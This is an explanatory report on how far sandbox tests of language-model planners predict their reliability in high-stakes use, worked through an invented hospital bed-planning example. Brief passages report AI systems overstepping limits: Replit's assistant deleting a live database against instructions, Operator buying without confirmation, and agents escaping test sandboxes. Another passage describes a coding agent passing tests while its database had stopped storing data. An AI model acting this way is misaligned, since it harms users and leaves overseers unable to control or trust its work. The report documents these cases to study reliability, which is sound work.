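# Reliability of language-model planners in high-stakes use, and whether sandbox results predict deployment

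## Language-model planners and what a sandbox test is meant to show

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in response to text and often images. An LLM-based planner is a system in which an LLM chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. People, software or machines may carry out the actions. Before a planner does real work, developers usually test it in a sandbox, a simulated or isolated environment where its actions have no real consequences. Whether the results hold in real use is a separate question, which matters most where a mistake can injure someone.

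The following example, including its figures, is invented to clarify the terms. A hospital group runs a planner that proposes patient transfers and bed assignments across its sites. The planner produces 200 plans a day, or 73,000 a year, and staff carry out the ones they accept.

### The planning loop

The model itself only produces text. The rest is the work of the scaffold, the software around the model that feeds it information, gives it tools and turns its output into actions. One pass through the loop in the hospital group might go like this:

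1. **Goal.** A coordinator asks for a bed by 18:00 for an emergency patient who needs isolation.
2. **Observation.** The scaffold gives the model the patient's record and the current bed list.
3. **Proposed action.** The model picks bed 14 and asks for its cleaning status.
4. **Tool call.** The scaffold turns that request into a query to the cleaning database.
5. **Result.** Bed 14 is dirty, and no cleaner is free before 19:00.
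6. **Revised plan.** The model drops bed 14 and proposes moving another patient out of a clean isolation room.

*From Coarse to Fine* (2026) sets the same loop out formally. Given an instruction *u*, the system writes a plan *p* and takes a first action *a*₁, and the environment returns an observation *o*₁. Each later action is a random draw from a distribution that depends on everything so far:

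*a*ₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | *u*, *p*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ )

The loop ends when the task is complete or the steps run out. The model samples each action, so two runs from the same starting point can differ. Each sample depends on all earlier observations, so one unrealistic reply from a simulator can alter every later choice.

Planners differ in how freely they can change a plan. The planner in *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) rewrites its remaining steps after each result, leaves completed steps unchanged and stops after 15. Other systems plan from the task description alone, without observing their environment. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) calls these offline planners and reserves "online agent" for a system that inspects or changes its environment as it goes. The paper also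 gives the standard definition of a valid plan, which requires every action to be possible in the state in which it occurs and the final state to satisfy the goal. Under this definition, a hospital bed plan that puts a patient in a dirty bed along the way is invalid even if everyone ends up in the right place, but a test that scores only the outcome would pass it.

A test of the bare model is a poor guide to the planner because the scaffold strongly affects the result. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, cite a case in which a new scaffold around an unchanged model raised the share of its machine-learning solutions that beat the median human from 13.6% to 59.1%. In other cases they cite, models that refused harmful requests in chat carried them out when a scaffold gave them tools. Developers therefore have to test the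 whole system in a particular version. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that when a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, the developer must retest whatever the change affects, because the old evidence may no longer apply.

### Advice, software and machines

The bed planner advises people, so a coordinator can reject a bad proposal if they have the time and information to notice it, but the flaw may be hard to see. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) had models play a patient, a physician and an operations manager, and choose between ways of running an emergency department. Each option came with an average waiting time and a number of weekly opening hours for a minor injuries unit. The researchers wanted to infer from the choices how much weight each role put on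 waiting against cost. The choices mostly depended on which option came first. The waiting times and hours improved on presentation order as a predictor in only two of six combinations of model and role. A manager who saw only the final weights could not tell that the order of the options had affected the choices behind them.

When a planner acts through software, there may be no coordinator between its proposal and the effect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two such cases. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

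Planners can also direct machines. In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had Anthropic's model Claude plot routes for the Perseverance rover on Mars. The rover drove 210 metres on one day and 246 on another. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the team first ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables. The engineers also reviewed the routes themselves and made minor changes, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. One change was at a narrow corridor, where ground-level photographs that Claude had not received gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side.

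JPL used its simulation to check one plan before sending it. Most sandbox tests have the more ambitious aim of predicting how a planner will do on plans it has not yet made.

### What makes a use high-stakes

A use is high-stakes when a failure can do severe or irreversible harm, especially if there is little time to correct it. Driving a rover on Mars meets both conditions, although the harm is to the machine. A signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive, so operators see the result of a command only after the rover has acted on it, and in 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never moved again. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, lists the harms to people and their surroundings that make an event a "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,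 a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

In such uses, a rare failure matters more than average performance. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a good average score. In the hospital group, 1% of plans is 730 a year, and one in 10,000 is about seven. Most bad bed plans make somebody wait an hour. A plan that puts an infectious patient in an open bay, or sends a patient on a ventilator to a site with no intensive-care bed, is a different kind of failure, and 199 good plans on the same day do not offset it.

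### Fidelity, deployment and the operating domain

Deployment means real use, in which the bed planner's proposals reach staff and affect patients. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves or performs in simulation and in real use. Its size depends partly on fidelity, which is how closely the simulated environment's responses match those of the real one. An environment can have high fidelity in one respect and none in another. For example, a simulated ward might copy every bed number exactly but assume that a porter is always free.

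Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built a test hospital similar to the invented one. It allows six actions: admit, transfer, discharge, clean a bed, block a bed and unblock it. A patient can enter a bed only if it is free, clean, unblocked and in the right ward, and a patient who needs isolation can enter only an isolation bed. Transfers and discharges leave the old bed dirty. When an online agent attempts an action that breaks a rule, the run ends. With these rules, researchers can judge every step exactly, which they could do in hardly any real hospital. However, the planner can look up the true state of everything, and nothing changes unless the planner changes it. On a real ward, a nurse may forget to mark a bed as clean, or another coordinator may take the bed first.

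Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, say that such tests assume a "clean interface", with stable and fully specified rules, reliable tools and a single explicit goal. They point out that even a request to bring supplies to a hospital room carries unstated conditions about permissions and quiet hours. They tested five models without a clean interface, in a grid game with hidden rules, faulty observations and changes halfway through. No model finished more than half of its games at any grid size. The game is itself a stylised simulation, so its success rates do not predict success rates on a hospital ward. But the results are a reason to distrust a high score from a test in which nothing in the planner's environment goes wrong.

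No sandbox covers every condition, so developers need to say which ones they have covered. The operating domain is the set of stated conditions under which a system should work and for which its developers have gathered evidence. The idea comes from automated driving, where engineers call it the "operational design domain". *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes it as a foundation for both design and verification. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending it to AI systems in general, and gives the example of a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather but may not be safe in a city or in a storm.

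The conditions need not be physical. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can drive down a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy bars it from doing so at certain hours. If it goes anyway, it has left its domain and the safety guarantees no longer apply. The bed planner's domain might include adult wards at ordinary occupancy with a working bed database, and exclude children's wards, major incidents and computer outages. It should also include a rule for when conditions fall outside the domain, such as handing all bed planning back to the coordinators.

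### Two other kinds of sandbox

In computer security, a sandbox is a means of containment. The US standards agency NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox* defines it as a restricted, controlled environment that keeps potentially malicious software away from resources it isn't authorised to use. Testers use a sandbox to learn from a program's behaviour, and even a perfectly sealed one may look nothing like the place where the program will be used, such as a hospital. Many test sandboxes also need containment. Pan and colleagues mention security evaluations in which agents escaped the test environment and affected real systems.

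A regulatory sandbox is a legal trial scheme. Under the AI Act, a public authority sets up a controlled framework in which a company may develop and test an AI system under supervision for a limited time, "where appropriate in real-world conditions", so a planner in a regulatory sandbox may be dealing with real patients. The UK and Norway already have such schemes for AI products, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Each EU member state should have one in operation by 2 August 2027, according to the timeline in the same service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A company that says it tested its product "in a sandbox" could mean any of these arrangements. Below, "sandbox" on its own means the test environment.

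### Three claims that a sandbox result may support

Suppose the hospital group's planner has done well in its sandbox. The group might want to conclude that the planner is better than a rival product, that it fails at some known rate, or that a particular failure cannot happen. People often infer one of these conclusions from another, though each needs different evidence.

**One system is better than another.** This is the least demanding claim. Both planners face the same simulated cases, so the sandbox can rank them correctly even if it is too easy for both, as long as its flaws affect them about equally. The ranking becomes unreliable when a flaw favours one planner. If the simulated bed list is always accurate, for example, double-checking never helps, so a planner that skips it will look faster than a more careful one. The comparison also needs enough cases. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues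 compared ways of prompting a model on 40 shared tasks and calculated that, with so many comparisons at once, a difference had to reach 25 percentage points before they could treat it as more than chance. In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's game, the leading model changed with the size of the grid, which they take as a sign that rankings are unstable. They may be right, but chance alone could produce much of that change. They ran 50 games per model at each size, which leaves a standard error of about seven points on each success rate, and the two models that traded the lead were between 2 and 14 points apart.

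**Failures occur at a given rate.** An example is "The planner puts a patient who needs isolation in an unsuitable bed once in 10,000 plans." A flaw that affects every planner equally can distort this rate, although it would cancel out in a comparison between planners. Supporting the claim requires an exact definition of the failure and the number of plans examined. Pan and colleagues insist that incident counts without exposure are not rates. Seven unsuitable placements in a year's 73,000 plans is about 1 in 10,000, while seven in a week's 1,400 is 1 in 200. The simulated cases must also contain difficult situations in roughly their real proportions, or the analyst must reweight them. The result is still a rate in simulation. Estimating the rate on the wards also requires a transfer factor, the ratio of the failure rate in deployment to the rate predicted from tests, which the sandbox alone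 cannot supply.

A single failure in a realistic sandbox refutes the claim that a given failure cannot occur, but no number of clean runs establishes it. Support for the claim has to come from how the system works. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a validator, a separate program that checks each action against fixed rules and blocks impossible ones before they are carried out. In the hospital group, a validator could reject every assignment of an isolation patient to a bed without isolation. Engineers can examine a short rule like that exhaustively, which they cannot do with a language model, and then use the sandbox to test whether every proposal passes through the validator. The guarantee still depends on the records, because the validator will approve the open bay if nobody has entered the patient's infection. The group can therefore defend only a narrower claim, that an unsuitable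 bed cannot get past the validator when the patient's record shows the need for isolation and the bed list is correct.

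## What theory says about transfer and rare failures

Theory limits how much a planner's success rate can change when the real environment differs slightly from the simulated one. It also gives the number of test runs needed to support a claim about a rare failure. No theorem gives the transfer factor for the hospital group's bed planner. Both results have short derivations, and most of the difficulty is in their assumptions.

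### Four places where a sandbox and a hospital can differ

Researchers usually describe a planner's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in some state. For the bed planner, the state is everything about the hospital that affects what happens next, whether or not anyone has recorded it. The planner receives an observation of the state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and a reward scores the result. If the planner sees only part of the state, the process is called a "partially observable" MDP, and *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) describes tool-using language models this way. The paper counts only the reward at the end of a run. If that reward is 1 for a successful plan and 0 for a failed one, the average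 reward is the success rate.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, write the sim-to-real gap for a planner π as

*G*(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

where ψₛ and ψᵣ are its simulated and real scores on the same measure. They propose that the gap arises in four channels: observation, action, transition and reward. The idea comes from robotics. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) had already noted, for instance, that most simulators let an action take effect at once although real machinery has delays. Liu and colleagues argue that developers of language-model agents are rediscovering such problems one at a time. The hospital group could meet all four:

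| Channel | In the sandbox | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Coordinators write complete requests in plain English. | A coordinator types "?noro, side rm asap". |
| Action | One function moves a patient. | Two functions have nearly the same name. One requests a move and the other books it. |
| Transition | A transfer either succeeds or returns an error. | The bed system times out halfway, after releasing the old bed but before reserving the new one. |
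| Reward | A plan gets full marks if every patient has a suitable bed by the deadline. | Staff also care how many sleeping patients the plan moves at 3 a.m. |

A reward gap can hide a complete failure. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells the computer scientist Ion Stoica's example of a coding agent that made a database about six times faster. The database passed its tests even though it had stopped storing data.

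The main example in Liu and colleagues' paper is an observation gap. Many tools expect inputs in English whatever language the user writes in. Given a request in Chinese, models often understood it and chose the right tool, but filled in a Chinese value that the tool could not use. In an earlier study that Liu and colleagues cite, switching from English to Chinese raised GPT-5's error rate from 13.5% to 28.5% and Qwen3-Next's from 5.5% to 46.5%. An English-only sandbox would therefore have ranked Qwen3-Next above GPT-5, which is the wrong order for a Chinese-speaking hospital. All five models in the comparison made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, which suggests that unfamiliarity with a language is not the whole explanation.

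*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) scores this fault separately from choosing the wrong tool or leaving out a value, so developers can see what to fix. Mixing languages in the tool descriptions also lowers performance. In *SEATauBench* (2026), the mean success rate fell from 0.68 with English descriptions to 0.55 with descriptions in five languages, and most of the drop came from adding the second language.

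The four channels are best used as a checklist, because they have no magnitudes attached and one fault can belong to several. For example, Liu and colleagues classify the language mismatch under observation because the user's request changed, but the invalid value appears in the planner's action. It is also unclear which channel matters most. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which changes to the reward hurt performance most, but elsewhere they write that the mismatch is often most severe in transitions.

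### How small differences add up over a plan

Suppose the sandbox and the hospital start from the same case, and the planner has seen the same history in both. The next result still has a different probability distribution in each. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event. For example, if a bed query never times out in the sandbox but times out 1% of the time in the hospital, and nothing else differs, the distance is 1%. Let ε be the largest such distance at any step.

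Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, work with the overlap between the two distributions. Applied to whole runs, their argument goes like this:

1. After one step, the sandbox and the hospital have at least 1 − ε of their probability in common.
2. Each further step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of whatever they still have in common.
3. After *H* steps, they share at least (1 − ε)ᴴ of the probability over complete runs.
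4. A run in the shared part has the same outcome in both places. Only the remainder can count as a success in one and a failure in the other.

Therefore

|sandbox success rate − real success rate| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game has a step limit of *H* = 200. With ε = 0.1%, the bound is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18 percentage points. With ε = 1%, it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 points, so a planner that succeeds in 95% of its sandbox runs could succeed in only 8% of real ones, even though the sandbox is at most 1% off at any step. The bound is much smaller for short plans. With ε = 1% and ten steps, it is just under 10 points.

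Older versions of this result added up the error at every step. For 200 steps at 1%, that gives 200 points, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to a proof that lets the errors take up more probability than is available. When *H*ε is small, the two methods nearly agree, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this linear growth as the best one can hope for in general.

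The bound requires a much smaller ε when failures are rare. Suppose the bed planner fails once in 10,000 plans in the sandbox, and the group wants a guarantee of at most two failures in 10,000 on the wards. Then ε would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for ten-step plans and about 1 in 2 million for 200-step plans. Checking a match that close would take a vast number of observations on real wards.

### Why this is a worst case

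The bound covers every planner and every pair of environments that meet its conditions, including the worst-case pair. Lobel and Parr construct such a pair with two states, a good one and a bad one that the process can never leave. The process stays in the good state forever in one environment, but in the other it falls into the bad state with probability ε at every step. If success means ending in the good state, the two success rates differ by exactly the bound. A hospital would match this example only if the sandbox were wrong by the full ε at every step, always in the same direction, and every deviation permanently ruined the plan.

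Most deviations do less damage. If a porter takes twelve minutes rather than five, the run changes but the patient may still get a suitable bed in time. Others are serious but repairable, as when the planner finds bed 14 occupied and picks another. Suppose deviations occur at 1% of steps, each would make the plan fail if left uncorrected, and the planner repairs 90% of them. Unrepaired deviations then occur at 0.1% of steps, and the loss over 200 steps is 18 percentage points instead of 87.

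However, the group cannot assume that 90%, because recovery cannot be measured in a sandbox where no tool fails. Liu and colleagues propose making the first call to a tool fail on purpose to see whether the planner recovers. An attempted repair can also make matters worse. If a transfer request times out but still goes through, a planner that repeats it may book two beds.

Another difficulty is finding the value of ε, because it is a maximum over all states and actions, which researchers can rarely assess in practice, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Analyzing one particular planner requires less information. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives a bound from the one-step errors along the runs that the planner produces under the true dynamics. An unrealistic children's ward in the sandbox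 therefore doesn't harm the prediction if the planner never places a patient there. But the relevant runs are those in the real hospital, where the planner may reach situations that it never met in the sandbox.

The calculation also assumes that the sandbox's scorer and the hospital define success the same way, so it covers the observation, action and transition channels but not reward. If the two would disagree about a fraction δ of the sandbox runs, the group has to add δ to the bound. The sandbox and the hospital must also have the same mix of cases. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes the general point in its title. People bring different tasks to the same model, so its failure rate can differ from person to person.

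### What a set of clean runs can show

Planners can fail without containing any programming error, as Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995) pointed out about an earlier generation of planning software in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*. They defined reliability as the probability that the system plans and carries out a response to a request before its deadline. Testers estimate such a probability by running the system on many requests and counting failures, and the best possible result is zero failures.

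Suppose the planner fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on *p*, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which leaves

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Three hundred clean runs therefore put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. A bound of 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean runs, as many plans as the hospital group makes in 150 days. The 95% confidence level means that a planner whose true failure rate is above the bound would complete every run without failing less than 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% probability that this particular planner's rate is below the bound. If one run fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the group needs about 47,000 runs to support the same claim.

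All this assumes that the judge, whether a person or a program, recognises every failure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that what counts as a failure for an LLM can be subjective and that scoring may be noisy. If the judge misses half of all failures, 30,000 runs with no detected failures put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.02% instead of 0.01%.

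A more common problem is that the runs are not independent. The group's 300 runs might consist of 30 bed shortages, each repeated ten times with a different patient name. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), language models' failures on templated arithmetic problems came mostly from a small subset of the inputs. If planners behave similarly, a planner that handles a shortage correctly once will probably handle it correctly the other nine times too. In the extreme case where the shortage alone determines the outcome, the group has only 30 independent results, which put an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate.

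Because the model samples its actions, repeating a scenario usually adds some information. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent runs, and the bound is 5.5%.

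Running a prompt repeatedly can help estimate how often a model will fail on that prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats each repeat as an independent trial and extrapolates to the number of failures in sustained use. This is reasonable for a model that will keep receiving the same prompts, but it gives no information about untested prompts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) addresses this by tracking uncertainty separately across attempts, tasks and scenarios.

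### Failure rates too low to test directly

Thirty thousand runs are feasible for a bed planner. Aviation has much stricter requirements, and the best-known arguments about the limits of testing started there.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in about 10 billion hours. They calculated that the expected time to see a single failure is over 1.1 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

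Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly, because the frequent faults are repaired early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total test time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long period without failures before they can trust the repaired version.

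Littlewood and Strigini also argued that an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and watches a system run for *t* hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failure. By this reasoning, 30,000 clean bed plans justify even odds that the next 30,000 will all be clean. They also described a limit that applies directly to sandboxes: the methods they reviewed could not use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment was.

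*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same zero-failure formula to driverless cars, using the US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Reported injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough. The argument therefore applies to the rarest outcomes, and mainly to evidence that a company wants before it puts the cars into service.

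Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the claim, the confidence required, the kind of system and how much testing somebody will pay for. They rejected some readers' view that the earlier papers had set a numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

### Getting more from each run

Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything that engineers know about a car before its first test mile. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, include that knowledge while trying not to exaggerate it. Their engineer states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is already a hundred times safer than a human driver. The method then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs that is consistent with this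 one. When testing produces no failures, that means placing the other 10% on a failure rate just above the one the engineer wants to rule out. The number of clean miles needed is approximately

*n* ≈ ln[ (1 − θ)*c* / (θ(1 − *c*)) ] / (*p* − *g*)

where θ is the prior confidence, *c* the confidence wanted at the end, *p* the rate to rule out and *g* the rate the engineers were aiming for. With θ at 90%, the 275 million miles become 69 million. With θ at 10%, they become 476 million, because the method treats every remaining doubt pessimistically.

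The same formula applies to the bed planner. Suppose the group wants to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, and its engineers aimed for one in a million. The group needs about 7,500 runs without a failure if it starts 90% confident that the engineers met their target, and about 52,000 if it starts 10% confident.

The prior confidence has to come from a separate source. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by ordinary means. In the hospital group, this could be the validator that rejects unsuitable beds. Earlier runs in the same sandbox could not supply the prior confidence, since the group would be counting the same evidence twice. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which develops the method further, concludes that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice, even with sound prior evidence.

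Poor records can also make the method's conclusions dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found this problem in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, which studied logs that count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers. A hospital log would have this flaw if it counted isolating a patient unnecessarily and placing an infectious patient in an open bay as the same kind of failure.

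**Stratified sampling** reduces the number of test runs needed by dividing cases into groups and testing the risky groups more heavily. Suppose that 2% of bed plans involve a patient who needs isolation, and the failure being measured is putting such a patient in an unsuitable bed. A failure rate of one in 10,000 across all plans is then one in 200 among isolation cases, so 600 clean runs on isolation cases support the same bound as 30,000 clean runs across all plans. This calculation depends on knowing the share of isolation cases. If it is really 6%, the bound on the overall rate is three times as high.

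**Accelerated testing** can mean running the tests faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that this helps with systems that receive few inputs. At a tenth of a second per test, reaching their one-in-a-billion target would take 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for a system with one input a month. They thought the second figure optimistic, because slow systems usually need longer to process each input and somebody has to check the answers. A bed planner is a slow system by their standards. If a simulated plan takes a minute, 30,000 of them take 500 hours on one machine, or about a day on 21 machines.

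Testers can also speed up a test by running difficult cases more often than they occur in real use and then correcting for the difference, a method called importance sampling. If a case makes up one in 1,000 real plans and one in ten test runs, each failure on it counts as a hundredth of a failure. The method works well when testers know where failures cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* found such clusters and used them to estimate low failure rates from fewer samples. The method may work less well for a planner that samples each action once, because failures are less consistent when the model gives a single answer than when it takes a majority vote over several.

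Choosing the difficult cases is harder for software than for a bridge, which engineers can load until it bends. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper attributes software failures to particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so a sandbox with twice as many patients may still not include the combination that causes a failure. The correction also requires knowing how often each case occurs in real use, and Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically depend on validated simulation models.

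### Why more runs do not close the gap

By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini could write that faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Doubts about the test environment and the judge then became more important. The reason is clear if the error in a sandbox estimate is split into two parts:

estimate − real rate = (estimate − sandbox rate) + (sandbox rate − real rate)

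The first part is sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The second is the simulator's error, which does not depend on *n*.

Suppose a planner's failure rate is 2% in the sandbox and 5% on the wards. If a sandbox test of 100 runs produces two failures, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2% to 7%, which is wide enough to include the rate on the wards. If a test of 10,000 runs produces 200 failures, the interval narrows to 1.7% to 2.3%, which excludes it. The larger test gives a precise estimate of the sandbox rate, but a manager who takes that estimate for the rate on the wards will be more confident and still wrong by three percentage points.

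The zero-failure bound and the compounding bound show the same thing together. For ten-step bed plans and an ε of 0.1%, the allowance for the simulator is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. If no run fails, the bounds are:

| Clean sandbox runs | Sandbox failure rate below | Allowance for the simulator | Real failure rate below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 1.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 1% | 1% |

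Going from 300 runs to 30,000 nearly halves the final bound. Another 970,000 runs lower it by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Halving ε would lower it by half a percentage point, but the group needs observations from real wards to do that, such as records of past requests that it can replay.

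## Sandbox tests of whether plans are valid and repeatable

The validity and repeatability of plans are comparatively easy to test in a sandbox. A program can check exactly whether a plan obeys a set of written rules, and repeated runs show whether the planner succeeds every time it gets the same task.

### How a program checks a plan

In a formal planning test, the tester writes down the objects, the starting state, the goal and the available actions, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it changes. A program called a validator then goes through the plan one action at a time. If an action's preconditions hold, the validator applies its effects; otherwise it stops and reports the step and the unmet condition. After the last action, it checks whether the final state satisfies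 the goal.

In the hospital group's opening example, the planner proposed moving another patient out of a clean isolation room to make space for an emergency patient, here called Ben. Ana is in isolation room 9 but no longer needs it, and Carl, in bed 22, is ready to go home. The goal is to have Ben in room 9 and Ana in bed 22. The rules simplify those of the test hospital built by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, where every vacated bed needs cleaning.

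| Step | Action | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discharge Carl from bed 22 | Carl is in bed 22 | Allowed. Bed 22 is now empty and dirty. |
| 2 | Clean bed 22 | Bed 22 is dirty | Allowed. Bed 22 is now clean. |
| 3 | Transfer Ana from room 9 to bed 22 | Ana is in room 9; bed 22 is empty and clean | Allowed. Room 9 is now empty and dirty. |
| 4 | Admit Ben to room 9 | Ben is waiting; room 9 is an isolation room, empty and clean | Violation: room 9 is dirty. |

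Room 9 was clean when the planner started, and step 3 made it dirty. A planner has to track the side effects of its own actions to avoid this mistake. Cleaning room 9 after step 3 would give a valid plan of five steps.

### How often models produce valid plans

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran 1,800 such tests. They used 50 tasks, ten of them impossible, in five domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, delivering packages, balancing load across servers, and managing hospital beds. The shortest valid plan for each of the 40 solvable tasks had between 2 and 63 actions, and all but five of these plans had fewer than 30. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. All four are old models that do not reason at length before answering. The researchers chose them because the prompting methods under test were designed for such models.

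When models had to write the whole plan in advance, the best result was 77.5%, from GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in words first. The best result fell to 40% when models acted one step at a time. The agents' behavior caused this drop, because they could have matched their advance-planning results by retrieving the full task description with four queries, writing a complete plan and then carrying it out. Instead, they checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions.

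Most plans failed because they included an action whose preconditions were not met. This accounted for 89% of failures in advance planning and 84% in step-by-step runs. Plans that followed every rule but missed the goal were much rarer.

Changing the prompt or the agent's design helped less than changing the model. Average success ranged from 17% to 61% across models and from 28% to 48% across prompting methods. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's score by 20 points, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Tree of Thoughts, which searches over several possible continuations, used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and lowered success for three of the four models. In the step-by-step runs, adding a critic (a second call to the same model to review each action) left rule violations almost unchanged and caused many more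 runs to exhaust their budget.

The models also rarely recognised that a task was impossible, such as delivering a package in a city after the researchers had removed its only truck. They recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts, and 13 of those 32 were on a single task. A bed planner with the same weakness would propose an illegal placement when no legal one exists, which is when staff are under the most pressure to accept it.

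*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) reports results for newer models. Its current version uses plans that eight models generated in four domains between June and September 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 produced valid plans 54% of the time, GPT 6 Sol 52%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 41%. Four small open models from the Gemma and Qwen families ranged from 5% to 11%. The researchers expected 16,000 plans but excluded 5,479 that were missing, timed out or unreadable. Counting those as failures would lower at least some of the rates.

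Across all eight models, 58.3% of the invalid plans broke a rule at the first action. Armony and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models do not track the state. But at the first action, the state is still exactly as the prompt describes it. A model that lost track of the state would tend to fail later, as in the example with Ben and room 9. Failure at the first action more likely means that the model never checked the action's preconditions against the prompt's description.

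The pooled figure also does not show a difference in how the strongest models fail. Of GPT 6 Sol's plans, 73% obeyed every rule but only 52% were valid. Over 40% of its invalid plans therefore broke no rule but did not reach the goal. In the satellite-scheduling domain, 97% of its plans obeyed the rules and 39% succeeded.

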